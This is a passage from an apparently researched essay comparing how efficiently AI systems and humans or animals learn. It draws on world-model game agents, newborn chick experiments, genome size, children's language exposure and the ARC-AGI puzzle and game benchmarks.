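The world model is unreliable at first, so the program relies more on actual rewards early in training and when learning from recent play.

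EfficientZero V2 has a median score of 1.29 and a mean of 2.43, about 1.0 of which comes from just two games, Breakout and Demon Attack. The program beats the human score in 15 games and loses in the other 11, which are Alien, Amidar, Battle Zone, Chopper Command, Freeway, Frostbite, Hero, Kangaroo, Ms. Pac-Man, Private Eye and Seaquest. Some of the losses are very large, as in Private Eye, where it scored about 100 points and people scored almost 70,000.

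Knoche points out that most of the games EfficientZero V2 wins easily need quick reactions and give frequent rewards. The games it loses tend to require exploring a maze, waiting for the right moment or doing many things before a reward arrives. In Freeway, for example, the player has to cross a busy road and scores only on reaching the other side. A person who sees the road assumes that the point is to cross it, but EfficientZero V2 scored zero. A world model can't make up for the lack of rewards, because a program that has never received one has little basis for predicting where one might be.

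Missing priors may not explain every loss to people. BBF, which also learns from scratch and has no world model, narrowly beats the human score in Chopper Command and more than doubles it in Kangaroo. That leaves nine games in which people beat every program that Wang and colleagues compared.

Newer systems have not clearly surpassed EfficientZero V2. *Accurate and Efficient World Modeling with Masked Latent Transformers* (2025) still described it as the best on the benchmark. *Identifiable Token Correspondence for World Models* (2026) claims a new record for the interquartile mean, which averages the middle half of the results and so reduces the influence of games like Breakout. Its baseline is Simulus, an earlier system of the same type, so the claim may not extend to EfficientZero V2.

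*Mixture-of-World Models* reports a score of 110.4% of the human level with one model for all 26 games. One model takes less storage than 26 separate ones, but it is still trained on every game. The paper doesn't test whether training on 25 games makes the last one faster to learn, which would be more relevant to unfamiliar fields.

Atari is also unusually easy to model. *Simple, Good, Fast* (2025) notes that all the games in the benchmark are deterministic, so the same actions from the same position always have the same result, which is true of few practical fields.

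### Practice inside a world model

Danijar Hafner and colleagues' Dreamer programs practise inside a world model. DreamerV3, described in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023), was the first program to collect diamonds in Minecraft from scratch, without human examples or a planned series of tasks. Every copy the researchers trained did so within 100 million steps. Experienced players, who have already learned the game, take about 20 minutes, or some 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions.

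Its successor, Dreamer 4, learned without playing the real game. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) gave it 2,541 hours of recorded play by paid contractors. It first learned to predict the video, then to imitate useful actions and predict rewards. Finally, it improved through reinforcement learning inside its own predictions. In 1,000 test games of an hour each, it made an iron pickaxe in 29% and found diamonds in 0.7%. An earlier program trained on about 100 times as much video found no diamonds.

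Most of this learning doesn't require a record of the player's inputs. When the researchers supplied the key presses and mouse movements for only 100 of the 2,541 hours, the world model learned most of what it could about the effects of actions. When they withheld these records for two regions of the game that look very different from the main one, the model's predictions there still achieved roughly three quarters or more of the improvement that full records gave.

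This is real transfer, but the model had already been trained on video of both regions. In an earlier test without video of one region, its predictions for that region were poor. What it learned about the effects of actions carried over to new surroundings, but it needed in-domain data to learn the surroundings.

A comparison with Gemma 3, a model pretrained on much more general data, supports the same conclusion. When the researchers trained programs to imitate the contractors, starting from Gemma 3 worked better than starting from scratch, but starting from the Minecraft world model, which had learned by watching the game, worked better still.

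Byrnes objects to using such programs to argue that AI has caught up with human efficiency. Even if AlphaZero needed only 100 real games to learn the rules of chess and could have simulated the other 39,999,900, he would still consider the 40 million figure important, because the program would still have needed all that practice. A person who imagines a chess game also uses up waking time, during which she mostly isn't learning from her senses. One commenter suggested that people might run many fast simulations unconsciously, but Byrnes doesn't find that plausible.

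The computing time supports his point. *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) reports that reproducing DreamerV3's training on one Atari game takes about four hours on a single graphics card, while DIAMOND, another world-model program, takes about six days. Each program gets only two hours of actual play.

His objection matters less to whether a system could master an unfamiliar field quickly. If real trials are scarce but computing power is plentiful, a program that can turn one trial into thousands of imagined ones has a practical advantage, whether or not it learns like a person. But it first needs enough data from the field to build an accurate world model, which for Dreamer 4 meant more than a working year of recorded play.

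### Recognising a blurred picture after one example

Human learning from a single example can also depend on a lot of earlier learning. A Mooney image is a photograph reduced to blurry patches of black and white, and most people can't tell what it shows even after several looks. After seeing the original photograph, they recognise the Mooney image easily. According to *Neural dynamics of visual ambiguity resolution by perceptual prior*, the effect can last for months or even a lifetime.

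In February 2026, researchers at NYU Langone, a New York medical centre, published a study of this effect in *Nature Communications*. They changed the pictures' size, position and orientation to find out what people had stored. Changing the size did not affect learning, but moving or rotating a picture weakened it. This suggests that people store a visual pattern rather than an abstract idea such as the breed of a dog.

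Brain scans matched these properties to activity in the high-level visual cortex. Electrode recordings showed that activity changed first in this region when people used the stored pattern to recognise an image. Washington Square News (2026), New York University's student newspaper, reports that this part of the study included only 19 patients over six years, because the researchers could test only people who already had electrodes implanted to treat seizures.

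The team then built a neural network with a separate module for storing information from past images. After training on many images, it learned from a single example about as well as people do, and better than leading models without such a module. It needed that earlier training, much as an adult relies on years of visual experience when taking the test.

The study supports the objection for this skill, but the skill is very narrow. Someone who has seen the original photograph has almost been given the answer to the blurred one, whereas someone learning a new field has to handle cases that none of her examples covered.

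## Newborn chicks, children and the genome

An adult playing a game without its familiar cues still has most of her other experience, while a newborn animal has far less. Anything that helps a chick learn on the day it hatches came from evolution or from its development inside the egg, so chicks raised in strictly controlled conditions give some idea of how much evolution supplies.

Justin and Samantha Wood's group at Indiana University works with chicks because they can walk on their first day and survive without a parent, so the researchers can control everything the chicks see. Chicks also imprint, which means they become attached to something they see soon after hatching, normally their mother, and try to stay near it. A chick that goes to the object it imprinted on rather than another has recognised it.

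### Chicks raised with one object

In an experiment published in 2013, Justin Wood raised 35 chicks that had hatched in darkness. Each spent its first week alone in a white chamber with screens on two opposite walls. The only object it saw was a small virtual shape that rocked back and forth through 60 degrees. In the second week, Wood regularly put this shape on one screen and an unfamiliar one on the other, and recorded which one the chick spent more time with.

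Wood showed each chick its familiar object from 12 ranges of angles, 11 of them new to the chick. The unfamiliar object had the same size and colour, and it appeared from the angle at which the chick had always seen the familiar one. On most trials, the unfamiliar object was therefore a closer pixel-by-pixel match to what the chick had seen before. The chicks still did well, and Wood concluded that machinery for recognising objects from any angle is inherent in the newborn brain.

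Eleven years later, he and his co-authors revised that conclusion in *Parallel development of object recognition in newborn chicks and deep neural networks* (Pandey, Lee and colleagues, 2024). They copied the chamber in a video game engine, moved a virtual camera around it and trained neural networks from scratch on the unlabeled images. For instance, one method altered each image in two ways and taught the network to treat the two versions as alike and all other images as different. The researchers then froze the network and trained a simple classifier on its output to tell the two objects apart. They tested the classifier on viewing angles it hadn't trained on, where guessing would score 50%.

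Five such methods, all convolutional networks, scored between 68.5% and 82.6% after training on 10,000 images. The design of these networks includes a prior, the assumption that neighbouring pixels are related. The researchers could measure the value of that prior by testing networks whose parameters were still random.

| Convolutional network | Score with random parameters | Score after training |
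|---|---|---|
| 4 layers | 52.5% | 77.2% |
| 10 layers | 60.1% | 88.9% |
| 34 layers | 76.1% | 80.3% |

The deepest network has the most structure built in and gained the least from training. The shallowest started near chance and learned almost everything from the footage. (It used a different training method from the other two, which treated images less than a third of a second apart as alike.)

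Pandey, Wood and Wood (2023), in *Are Vision Transformers More Data Hungry Than Newborn Visual Systems?*, had already tried the experiment with vision transformers, which make no assumption about how pixels are arranged. Transformers of every size matched or beat the chicks in the main test, though the smallest did worse than the others and convolutional networks scored 7.3% higher. A prior about space therefore helps with this task but isn't required.

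### Whether the networks needed more data

The answer depends on how one counts a chick's images. Pandey and colleagues assume that an animal's visual system learns from about ten images a second. At that rate, a chick that sleeps half the time receives about 430,000 images on its first day and three million in its first week. The networks received at most 80,000, and the best one stopped improving at around 20,000.

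However, the networks went through their images 100 times. That makes two million presentations for 20,000 images, which is close to a chick's first week of visual experience, and eight million for 80,000. Nobody knows how often a chick's brain replays what it has seen. Nor does anyone know how early in that week the chick had learned enough, because the tests began only in the second week. The figures rule out the enormous gap that people usually assume, but they don't show that either learner is more efficient.

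The classifier also gave the networks help that the chicks didn't have. In the main test, it trained on labelled images of both objects from 11 of the 12 ranges of angles, whereas each chick had seen one object from one range, without labels. When the classifier trained on labelled images from a single range, the networks scored lower but stayed well above chance. In the strictest version, the researchers trained a decoder to redraw the familiar object from the network's output, using no labels and no images of the second object. They then tested whether the decoder redrew the familiar object more accurately than the unfamiliar one. The time-based convolutional network and three of the four transformers passed. This is the fairest comparison, but passing shows only that the average error was lower for the familiar object, which is a weaker result than choosing correctly most of the time.

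The researchers also trained networks on footage from cameras that adults wore in daily life. These networks had never seen the chamber or its object, yet they did about as well on the same test, some slightly better and some slightly worse. Experience of other things can apparently replace experience of the object itself for a skill as basic as coping with a change of viewpoint.

### Networks that have to move

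A chick decides where to go instead of just watching footage, and nobody rewards it for going there. In *A newborn embodied Turing test for view-invariant object recognition*, Pak, Lee and colleagues (2023) trained 312 agents by giving the networks a virtual body and letting them wander the chamber for a million steps, with curiosity as their only reward.

The agents did much worse than the chicks. When the familiar object was on one screen and the other screen was blank, the chicks spent 88% of their time near the object and the agents spent 59%. Every chick imprinted, but only 37% of the agents did. In the full test with new angles, 87% of the chicks recognised their object, compared with 5% of the agents. Another 21% of the agents preferred the wrong object, which matched the original more closely pixel by pixel.

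The agents' reward is more likely to be the main reason than poor vision, since similar networks had learned to recognise the same objects from footage. The agents were rewarded for novelty, while an imprinted chick seeks out what it already knows. Evolution gave chicks a drive to stay close to one object and keep looking at it, which the agents lacked. But the agents also had very small networks, with only two convolutional layers, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of the drive.

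### Where chicks fail

Chicks learn quickly only from suitable material. *The Development of Object Recognition Requires Experience with the Surface Features* reports that chicks raised with solid-looking objects learned to recognise them in each of three experiments, but chicks raised with line drawings of the same objects did not. Line drawings are simpler than shaded objects and people recognise them easily, but chicks' ancestors never needed to.

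Movement also affects what chicks learn. If an object moves too fast while a chick is learning it, the chick's memory of it is distorted in the direction of the movement. Wood and Wood (2015), in *A chicken model for studying the emergence of invariant object recognition*, raised ten chicks with an object shown in only three images, which changed every second. The chicks chose it over an unfamiliar object on 59% of trials. This preference is above chance but not very strong. It is still remarkable given only three images, although a chick that walks around a screen gets many different views of each.

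These failures support the objection that efficient learning depends on a prior that fits the environment. But the prior in this case is fairly broad, because the expectation that things have surfaces and move smoothly would hold for almost anything a chick might meet outside a laboratory.

### How much the genome can hold

People often explain human efficiency by saying that evolution did our pretraining for us. Patel replies in *The data black hole at the center of AI* that the genome is too small to have stored the result. He puts it at three gigabytes, which counts a whole byte for each base, the chemical letter of DNA. There are only four letters, so each needs two bits:

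$$3.1\text{ billion bases}\times 2\text{ bits}=6.2\text{ billion bits}\approx 775\text{ megabytes}$$

The correction strengthens his argument. He estimates that the largest language models have about five trillion parameters. At one byte each, those would fill more than 6,000 genomes. The brain has at least 100 trillion connections between neurons, and storing one bit about each would take about 16,000 genomes. Only 1–2% of the genome codes for proteins, and much of the rest has nothing to do with the brain.

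People aren't born with anything like a trained model's parameters. Patel thinks evolution more likely found good settings for the learning process, and that the equivalent of training still happens within a lifetime. This seems right, but we can infer very little from it about how strong the inherited prior is, because a prior doesn't have to be a list of connections.

The neuroscientist Anthony Zador used a similar calculation in *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn from animal brains* (2019) to argue that much is innate. Spiders hunt as soon as they hatch and a foal walks within hours, which leaves little time for learning. Since the genome can't list every connection, Zador argues, it must contain rules for wiring a brain, and only fairly simple and widely useful rules can pass through this "genomic bottleneck".

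He and his colleagues later tested the idea on artificial networks, in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (2024). They gave every neuron in a network a short label. A second, much smaller network took the labels of any two neurons as input and produced the strength of their connection. The researchers trained the small network so that the large one it generated would perform well. The small network could be several orders of magnitude smaller than the full list of connections, and the large network could still come close to fully trained performance before training on any data of its own. On harder problems, the large network also learned related tasks faster.

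This shows that a compact code can carry ability, but not that such a code is easy to find. The small network needed plenty of training on the original task, and evolution went through a similar process over hundreds of millions of years.

The untrained convolutional networks in the chick experiments are a simpler example. A programmer can describe the 34-layer design in a few pages of code, and with random parameters it was already most of the way to its final score. The sample bound for Solomonoff-style priors gives a rough idea of how much a short code could reduce the number of examples needed. At an error rate of 5%, each additional bit of useful prior lowers the bound by about 14 examples. A hundred thousand such bits, about a sixty-thousandth of the genome, would lower it by 1.4 million examples.

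But the genome's size limits the kind of prior that evolution can provide. The genome has room for expectations about space, objects and other people, and perhaps for a very good learning method. It is too small to hold detailed knowledge of thousands of separate fields, most of which are too recent to have shaped human evolution anyway. This supports the optimistic view, because if most of the human advantage fits in a few hundred megabytes, it must consist largely of things that are useful in many fields, and engineers could in principle build an equivalent into a machine.

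### Practice before birth

Evolution can also supply a prior through practice, without encoding it directly in the genome. Before an animal's eyes open, waves of spontaneous activity sweep across its retina. In *Transformers self-organize like newborn visual systems when trained in prenatal worlds*, Pandey, Wood and Wood (2026) trained vision transformers on up to 160,000 images of simulated waves, with the simulation's settings based on recordings from chicks.

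Before training, the transformers had none of the structure that neuroscientists find in newborn visual systems. After training, their early layers responded to edges and their later layers to shapes, and each layer covered a wider part of the image than the last. A chick's visual system may therefore be partly learned by the time it hatches, from data that its own body produced.

The simulation shows that waves could do this, but not that they are enough in a real embryo. The waves themselves are inherited. Instructions for producing them take up far less space in the genome than instructions for every edge detector would, so this is another way for a short code to produce a lot of structure.

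Something similar works for language models. Knoche describes a 2026 experiment by Lee and colleagues, who trained a model on 160 million tokens of moving grid patterns before showing it any text. A simple hidden rule generated each pattern, so the model had to work out the rule to predict what came next. It then learned from ordinary text 1.4 to 1.6 times as fast as a model trained from scratch. It also did better than a model first trained on ten times as many tokens of web text. The gain is modest compared with a gap of many thousandfold, but it came from training data that contained no words or facts about the world.

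### Rewards as an inheritance

The neuroscientist Adam Marblestone has proposed that evolution's most important discovery was what to learn from. A learning system needs a loss function or a reward function, a formula that scores its performance and determines what the system learns from its experience. As Knoche explains the idea, the genome encodes drives such as hunger, pain, curiosity and an interest in other people, and these direct a lifetime of learning towards useful things.

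The idea fits the size limit well, since a drive can take far less space to specify than the behaviour it produces. A chick's genome needs a rule like "stay near the first thing that moves" rather than a picture of a hen, because the chick can learn what a hen looks like from its surroundings.

As evidence from machines, Knoche cites Atari games with very rare rewards, such as *Montezuma's Revenge*. Standard programs made almost no progress on them. Agent57, a program that rewarded itself for reaching unfamiliar situations, beat the standard human score on all 57 games in its test set. However, Agent57 wasn't limited to two hours of play, so its results show that a good drive can make a task learnable but are much weaker evidence about whether it makes learning quick.

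Knoche also thinks that copying these drives would take a lot of resources. Curiosity may be simple enough to write down, but the more specific social drives came from a very long search. He says Byrnes gives most of the credit to the brain's learning algorithm and little to its rewards. The chick experiments can't settle which matters more, because a chick has both its drives and its learning algorithm from the start.

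### What a child hears

Language is harder to inherit than vision. Nobody is born knowing a particular language, and evolution has had far less time to adapt to speech than to objects. Yet children learn to talk from far fewer words than a language model is trained on.

The Stanford cognitive scientist Michael Frank told *MIT Technology Review* in August 2026 that toddlers begin to produce good sentences after hearing about 10 to 30 million words (Wilkins, 2026, *Even Babies Are Still Way Better at Learning Than AI Models*). If you train GPT-2 on 30 million words, he said, "you get a nonsense generator; you don't get a kid".

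Patel's figure of about 200 million words by adulthood may be too high. Recordings of young children suggest that they hear a few million words a year from adults, which Knoche extrapolates to tens of millions by the age of 12. Using Patel's figure, a model trained on 20 to 200 trillion tokens gets 100,000 to a million times as much language as a person.

However, that ratio compares two learners at different levels of performance. A large language model has a working knowledge of both organic chemistry and Portuguese contract law, which no 18-year-old has. Its developers also chose the amount of text because text was cheap, without trying to find the minimum needed. Measuring sample efficiency requires training a model on as many words as a child gets and testing how well it performs.

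Entrants in BabyLM, a yearly competition, train language models on no more than 100 million words, about what a child has heard by the age of 13, or on 10 million in a stricter category. The organisers test the models on grammar, question answering and other skills. In the first round, in 2023, they reported that the winning models outscored some that had trained on trillions of words. GPT-2's failure on 30 million words therefore reflects an old training recipe as much as the limits of neural networks in general.

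Later results have been less encouraging for anyone hoping to imitate children's learning directly. Many entrants had tried giving their models simple sentences before harder ones, but it made little difference. In the 2024 round, no entry beat the organisers' baseline at learning from text and pictures together, and models that used more computation generally scored higher. In 2025 the organisers limited how many times a model could go through its text, and the best entries tended to have new training objectives or network designs. So a model can learn a good deal of grammar from about as many words as a child encounters, but it usually needs many passes over them, and a 13-year-old can do much more with language than pass a grammar test.

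The linguists Van Oostendorp and D'Alessandro argue in *The Darwinian mind of the machine* (2026) that training a language model resembles the evolution of a species more than the upbringing of a child, so its data should be compared with millions of years of natural selection. They support the view, associated with Noam Chomsky, that children have an innate capacity for grammar. One of their examples is that Dutch speakers shorten *dat is* ("that is") to *das* in some sentences but never in others. Children get this right even though no parent explains the difference and most couldn't.

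Their argument is a fair warning against reading too much into language models' success at grammar. But it doesn't fully explain why models need so much more data than children, because the genome is too small. Training on trillions of tokens leaves a model with terabytes of parameters, full of vocabulary and facts, while the genome holds less than a gigabyte. Evolution could have given children a head start with grammar, but each child still has to learn the words. Evolution also differs from training in that mutations arise regardless of whether they help, while training calculates which way to adjust every parameter.

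### What a child sees

Children hear words while looking at things, holding them and wanting them. In Knoche's example, a child who hears "zebra" while someone points at a striped horse already knows about animals, stripes and pointing, and only has to attach the word to the animal. A model that reads only text has to work out what a zebra is from the surrounding words.

Knoche's figure of fifteen times as much information from the eyes as from a text corpus is an attempt to measure this advantage. It starts from the AI researcher Yann LeCun's estimate that each optic nerve fibre carries ten bytes a second. Knoche lowers that to about ten bits, based on measurements in guinea pigs, and accounts for both eyes seeing nearly the same scene. On these assumptions, a child's eyes send the brain about $2.4\times10^{15}$ bits over the 200 million seconds the child is awake by the age of 12. A corpus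 of 40 trillion tokens, at four bits of real information per token, contains $1.6\times10^{14}$ bits.

The result depends on these choices: the ratio drops from fifteen to four if each token counts as the 16 bits it takes up on a disk. The calculation also does not correct for how repetitive a child's life is. A child sees the same kitchen every morning, while a web corpus is far more varied, even with its duplicates. Byrnes adds that a fair comparison would also count the images on which the largest models train.

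He and Patel both think blind people are the better evidence. Byrnes recalls, without having checked, that more than 99% of the information reaching the brain is visual. If so, a sighted person receives about fifteen times as much sensory information as a text corpus contains, while someone blind from birth receives about 15% as much and is just as capable except at tasks that require sight. Knoche guesses that the other senses together might carry as much information as vision does, in which case a blind child would lose only half the total. On either view, deafblind people lose most of what remains, and Byrnes points out that they too are about as competent as everyone else.

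Patel goes further, arguing that deaf people who rely on signing and reading develop full general intelligence despite taking in far fewer than 200 million words. This is less convincing, because a deaf child whose parents sign fluently may take in about as much language through signing as a hearing child does through speech.

Even if the volume of sensory data matters little, a much smaller amount of the right experience could be essential. A deafblind child can seek out what she doesn't yet understand, and a teacher can correct the mistake she has just made. A commenter on Knoche's post thought this was an important difference from pretraining, in which a model trains on whatever text comes next, whether or not it already knows what the text contains.

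## Puzzles and games made to be unfamiliar: the ARC-AGI tests

Researchers can write problems for which most of what an adult already knows should be useless. Chollet did this in 2019 with a set of visual puzzles now called ARC-AGI-1. He wanted to measure how efficiently a person or program acquires a new skill, which is how he defines intelligence. The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit he co-founded, released harder puzzles, ARC-AGI-2, in March 2025 and a set of video games, ARC-AGI-3, a year later.

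AI systems did badly on each test at first and very well later. On the games, the best score rose from under 1% to 99.9% in about six months. That looks like strong support for the optimist, if the games really were unfamiliar to the models that solved them.

### How a grid puzzle works

Each puzzle typically shows two to six pairs of coloured grids, none larger than 30 by 30 squares. The same rule turns the first grid into the second in every pair. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Each puzzle uses a different rule.

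Here is one pair from a small made-up puzzle in this style, where R is red, B is blue and a dot is an empty square:

```
Before         After
. R R . .      . . . . .
. R . . .      . . . . .
. . . . B      . . . . .
. . . . .      . R R . .
. . . . .      . R . . .
```

The blue square has disappeared and the red shape has fallen to the bottom. In a second pair, a single green square disappears and a block of four yellow squares falls. After these two pairs, the rule could be that single squares disappear and everything else falls. But in a third pair, a purple shape of three squares disappears and an orange shape of five falls. So a better rule is to delete everything except the largest shape and let that one fall.

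To find this rule, the solver has to compare sizes, recognise falling and treat connected squares as one object. The red shape falls as a unit, which leaves a gap under its right-hand square. The puzzles are supposed to rely only on Core Knowledge of this kind, about objects, small numbers and geometry.

A solver must also prefer simple rules. The rule "Delete blue, green and purple, and drop red, yellow and orange" fits all three pairs, but it doesn't cover a grey shape.

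The foundation's paper on its newest test, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), reports that people take about 30 seconds on average to solve a puzzle from ARC-AGI-1 and about 300 seconds for one from ARC-AGI-2, whose rules can have several steps or depend on what a symbol in the grid stands for. The foundation tested the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles on more than 400 untrained people to make sure every puzzle was solvable.

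The paper also says that no prior knowledge or learned heuristics help with ARC-AGI-1, but this claim is too strong. The program that won the first public contest, in 2020, solved about 20% of the hidden puzzles by trying combinations of operations that its makers had written by hand. Those operations were prior knowledge, though they came from the makers' experience instead of the program's.

### Networks trained only on puzzles

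Several small networks have since done much better without reading any text. Vakde, in *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, describes one that learned from about a thousand puzzles:

1. Each pair of grids becomes a sequence of tokens.
2. The network starts with random parameters and trains to predict the next token. It trains on the practice puzzles and on the example pairs from the test puzzles, but the test answers stay hidden.
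3. Each puzzle has its own short list of adjustable numbers, which training also sets. These distinguish one puzzle's rule from another's, while all the puzzles share the rest of the network.
4. Given a test grid, the network continues the sequence token by token, and the continuation is its answer.

Training took an hour and a half on one gaming graphics card. The network solved 44% of the public evaluation puzzles in ARC-AGI-1 and 7% of those in ARC-AGI-2. Vakde says the 44% equals the score of the Tiny Recursive Model, whose paper won ARC Prize's top paper award in 2025. The foundation's technical report for that year, *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), discusses networks with only 7 million parameters and no pretraining.

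Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) describes a larger network that did better, a 75-million-parameter transformer trained from scratch. It solved about 76% of the ARC-AGI-1 public evaluation set with two attempts per puzzle. Training and answering together took a little over four hours on one graphics processor. The developers measured both results themselves.

These networks start with random parameters, but their developers still supply knowledge through the design and the training data. Cognizant's design preserves the two-dimensional layout of the grids, so the network doesn't have to learn that squares have neighbours above and below. The network also trains on altered copies of the examples, a technique called augmentation. If a developer adds a rotated copy of every pair, for example, the network learns that most rules work the same way in any orientation,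 which the developer already knew.

The practice puzzles probably contribute the most. Vakde points out that they contain every concept the evaluation puzzles need. A person who solves her first ARC puzzle in 30 seconds has never seen another one, whereas these networks have trained on hundreds. Although they learn from scratch, they have plenty of domain-specific experience. Their results illustrate Baxter's theorem, in which practice on many related tasks reduces the number of examples needed for each new one.

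They appear to learn quite narrow skills from this practice. Cognizant's network fell from 76% to 17% on ARC-AGI-2, which uses the same kind of grid but combines rules in more complicated ways. Small networks can score higher, though. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), a news report on that year's contest, mentions a 76-million-parameter model trained from scratch that scored 35.69% on the ARC-AGI-2 public leaderboard.

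Other systems don't use the practice puzzles. CompressARC fits a tiny network to a single puzzle by compression, so it can't use anything from other puzzles. *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, by Case and Danger, describes AlexNot, which has no neural network and searches for short programs that reproduce the example pairs. A preference for short programs is also the basis of Solomonoff induction, but AlexNot doesn't try every program. It uses hand-written pattern detectors for things like objects to direct the search towards promising ones.

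AlexNot solved 13.33% of the ARC-AGI-2 public evaluation puzzles, using about 30 seconds of ordinary processor time on each. This modest score would have been close to third place in the previous year's contest, though that contest used different, private puzzles. AlexNot combined a general preference for simplicity with a small amount of core knowledge supplied by people, and this was enough to solve some puzzles from a few examples.

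### Seeing the grid

A person sees a puzzle as a picture, but a language model usually receives it as rows of numbers. If a grid is 30 squares wide and is read row by row, each square comes 30 places before the one directly below it, so the digits that form an L-shape obvious to the eye are scattered through the sequence.

This gives people an advantage that has little to do with abstract reasoning. A commenter in the debate between Byrnes and Knoche cited the 2025 paper *ARC Is a Vision Problem!* as evidence that even tests of abstract learning depend on human priors. Cognizant's result is consistent with this, since Cognizant credits the network's score partly to building in the two-dimensional layout.

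The same issue affects the newer games. The foundation says it designed them to be hard to reason about rather than hard to perceive, but *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) argues that perception, not planning, determines how well systems do on them. If that is right, a low score might mean that a model couldn't see the objects properly, and scores might rise partly because models see better.

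### Pretrained models on the same puzzles

Pretrained models now solve almost all the grid puzzles. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 97.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 90.4% on ARC-AGI-2 in July 2026, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. In the 2026 contest, whose results came out on 4 December, four teams passed 85% on the private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. The winner, Yi-Chia Chen of the Fields Model Initiative, scored 91.25%. Her team's system used open-source AI and had no internet access, according to its press release, *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize*.

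Pretraining alone was not enough for models to do well on these puzzles. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) notes that scores on ARC-AGI-1 stayed below 20% for five years while language models grew enormously. As of March 2026, models that answered without reasoning first still did poorly. Scores rose when developers let models work on each puzzle before answering, by writing out long chains of reasoning or through test-time training, a brief round of fine-tuning on the puzzle's own examples. One system that used test-time training reached 53.5% in the 2024 contest.

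So these models do work something out when they see a puzzle, but it is much less clear how new the puzzles are to them. *ARC-AGI-3* describes how a developer could produce millions of practice puzzles in a loop. A model writes puzzles, solves them, and checks the answers, and the developer then trains it on the reasoning that succeeded. The private test puzzles would still be unseen, but the model would have practised on something very close to each of them.

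The foundation believes that something like this has happened, whether on purpose or not. Its evidence comes from a test of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. Each colour in an ARC puzzle has a standard number. The prompt didn't give these numbers or mention ARC, but the model correctly wrote "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)" in its reasoning. It must have seen ARC material in training, although the test doesn't show how much it saw or how far that helped.

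### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 replaces the puzzles with games. Nobody tells the player what the keys do or how to win, so she has to collect the evidence herself. The screen is a grid of 64 by 64 squares in up to 16 colours, and nothing happens until she acts. Depending on the game, she can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a square.

One game, tu93, is a maze with guards and moving patrols. A newcomer might press a key to see what moves, find a wall, run into a guard and gradually work out where to go. Each game has at least six levels. The first is easy and introduces the basic idea, and later levels combine what the player has learned.

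The designers avoided letters, numbers, recognisable pictures such as keys, and conventions such as green meaning "go". This resembles hiding the meaning of objects in Dubey's platform game, but objects still behave like physical objects, and gravity may still pull them down.

*Schema* (2026) divides the 135 games into 25 public ones, 55 semi-private ones that the organisers use to test models, and 55 private ones for the contest. Results from the different sets aren't interchangeable.

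The score for a level depends on how many actions the player takes to complete it. If $h$ is the human baseline and $a$ is the model's number of actions, the model receives

$$\min\left(1,\left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2\right)$$

If people need 20 actions, a model that also needs 20 gets full marks. One that needs 40 gets 25%, and one that needs 200 gets 1%. An unfinished level scores zero, and later levels count more.

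The number of actions is a reasonable measure of experience because each action returns a new frame, and the player gets no other in-domain data. A model that tries everything scores badly even if it eventually wins. In July 2025, a program called StochasticGoose came first on an early version of the test with 12.58% by trying only actions that changed the screen. According to Scarfe, who interviewed its team for a podcast, this approach failed once the organisers began scoring efficiency.

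But the action count measures more than learning speed. It includes the moves needed to carry out a solution as well as those needed to find one, so a player who plans shorter routes scores better without having learned faster. The formula also leaves out computation, as Chollet's original definition does, so a model can simulate thousands of moves between two actions without affecting its score.

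### The human baseline

Headlines usually compare the models with a human score of 100%, which means that people managed to solve every game, not that a typical person would get full marks. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the official records that the average human tester scored 48%. A person who takes twice as many actions as the baseline loses three quarters of the marks, and someone who beats the baseline earns no extra marks to offset such losses.

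The baseline has changed since launch, when the foundation used the second-best of ten first-time players, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. The foundation now uses the median number of actions among the players who finished a level. These players came from a group of about 500 members of the public, not selected for puzzle skill. A median is easier to match than a second-best result, which may be why Claude Opus 4.6's score rose from 0.25% at launch to 0.50% when the foundation rescored the results in April.

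People also had little reason to limit their actions. They received $115 for a 90-minute session and $5 for each game they completed, so they could earn more by playing fast, and pressing a few extra keys to see what happens takes almost no time. A model that thinks for a long time before each move could therefore beat the baseline without learning faster in any everyday sense.

### From 0.5% to 99.9%

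Scores barely rose in the first months. Alberto's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* lists 0.43% for GPT-5.5, 1.5% for Claude Opus 4.8 and then 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Later in July, Opus 5 reached about 30%. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had two results on the same day, which ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports in detail. Faisal gives the figures for December.

| Model | Date | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
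|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March 2026, rescored | 0.50% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 7.8% | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 30.16% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | December 2026 | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | December 2026 | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | December 2026 | 81.2% | – |

A harness is the software that passes each frame to the model and each action back to the game. It also controls what the model can remember, which accounts for the large gap between the two columns.

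OpenAI looked into the harness in July because it was puzzled that a model capable of proving new theorems could barely play these games. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* reports that the foundation had earlier analysed 160 runs by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 and attributed their scores of under 1% to three such errors. OpenAI found that the harness was also a problem, because it threw away the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again from a list of past moves and brief notes.

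The harness also deleted the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. If each square takes one character, a frame takes 4,096, so the model had access to about 40 past frames at most. The harness could easily have deleted the frames from the first levels, which introduced the game's basic rules.

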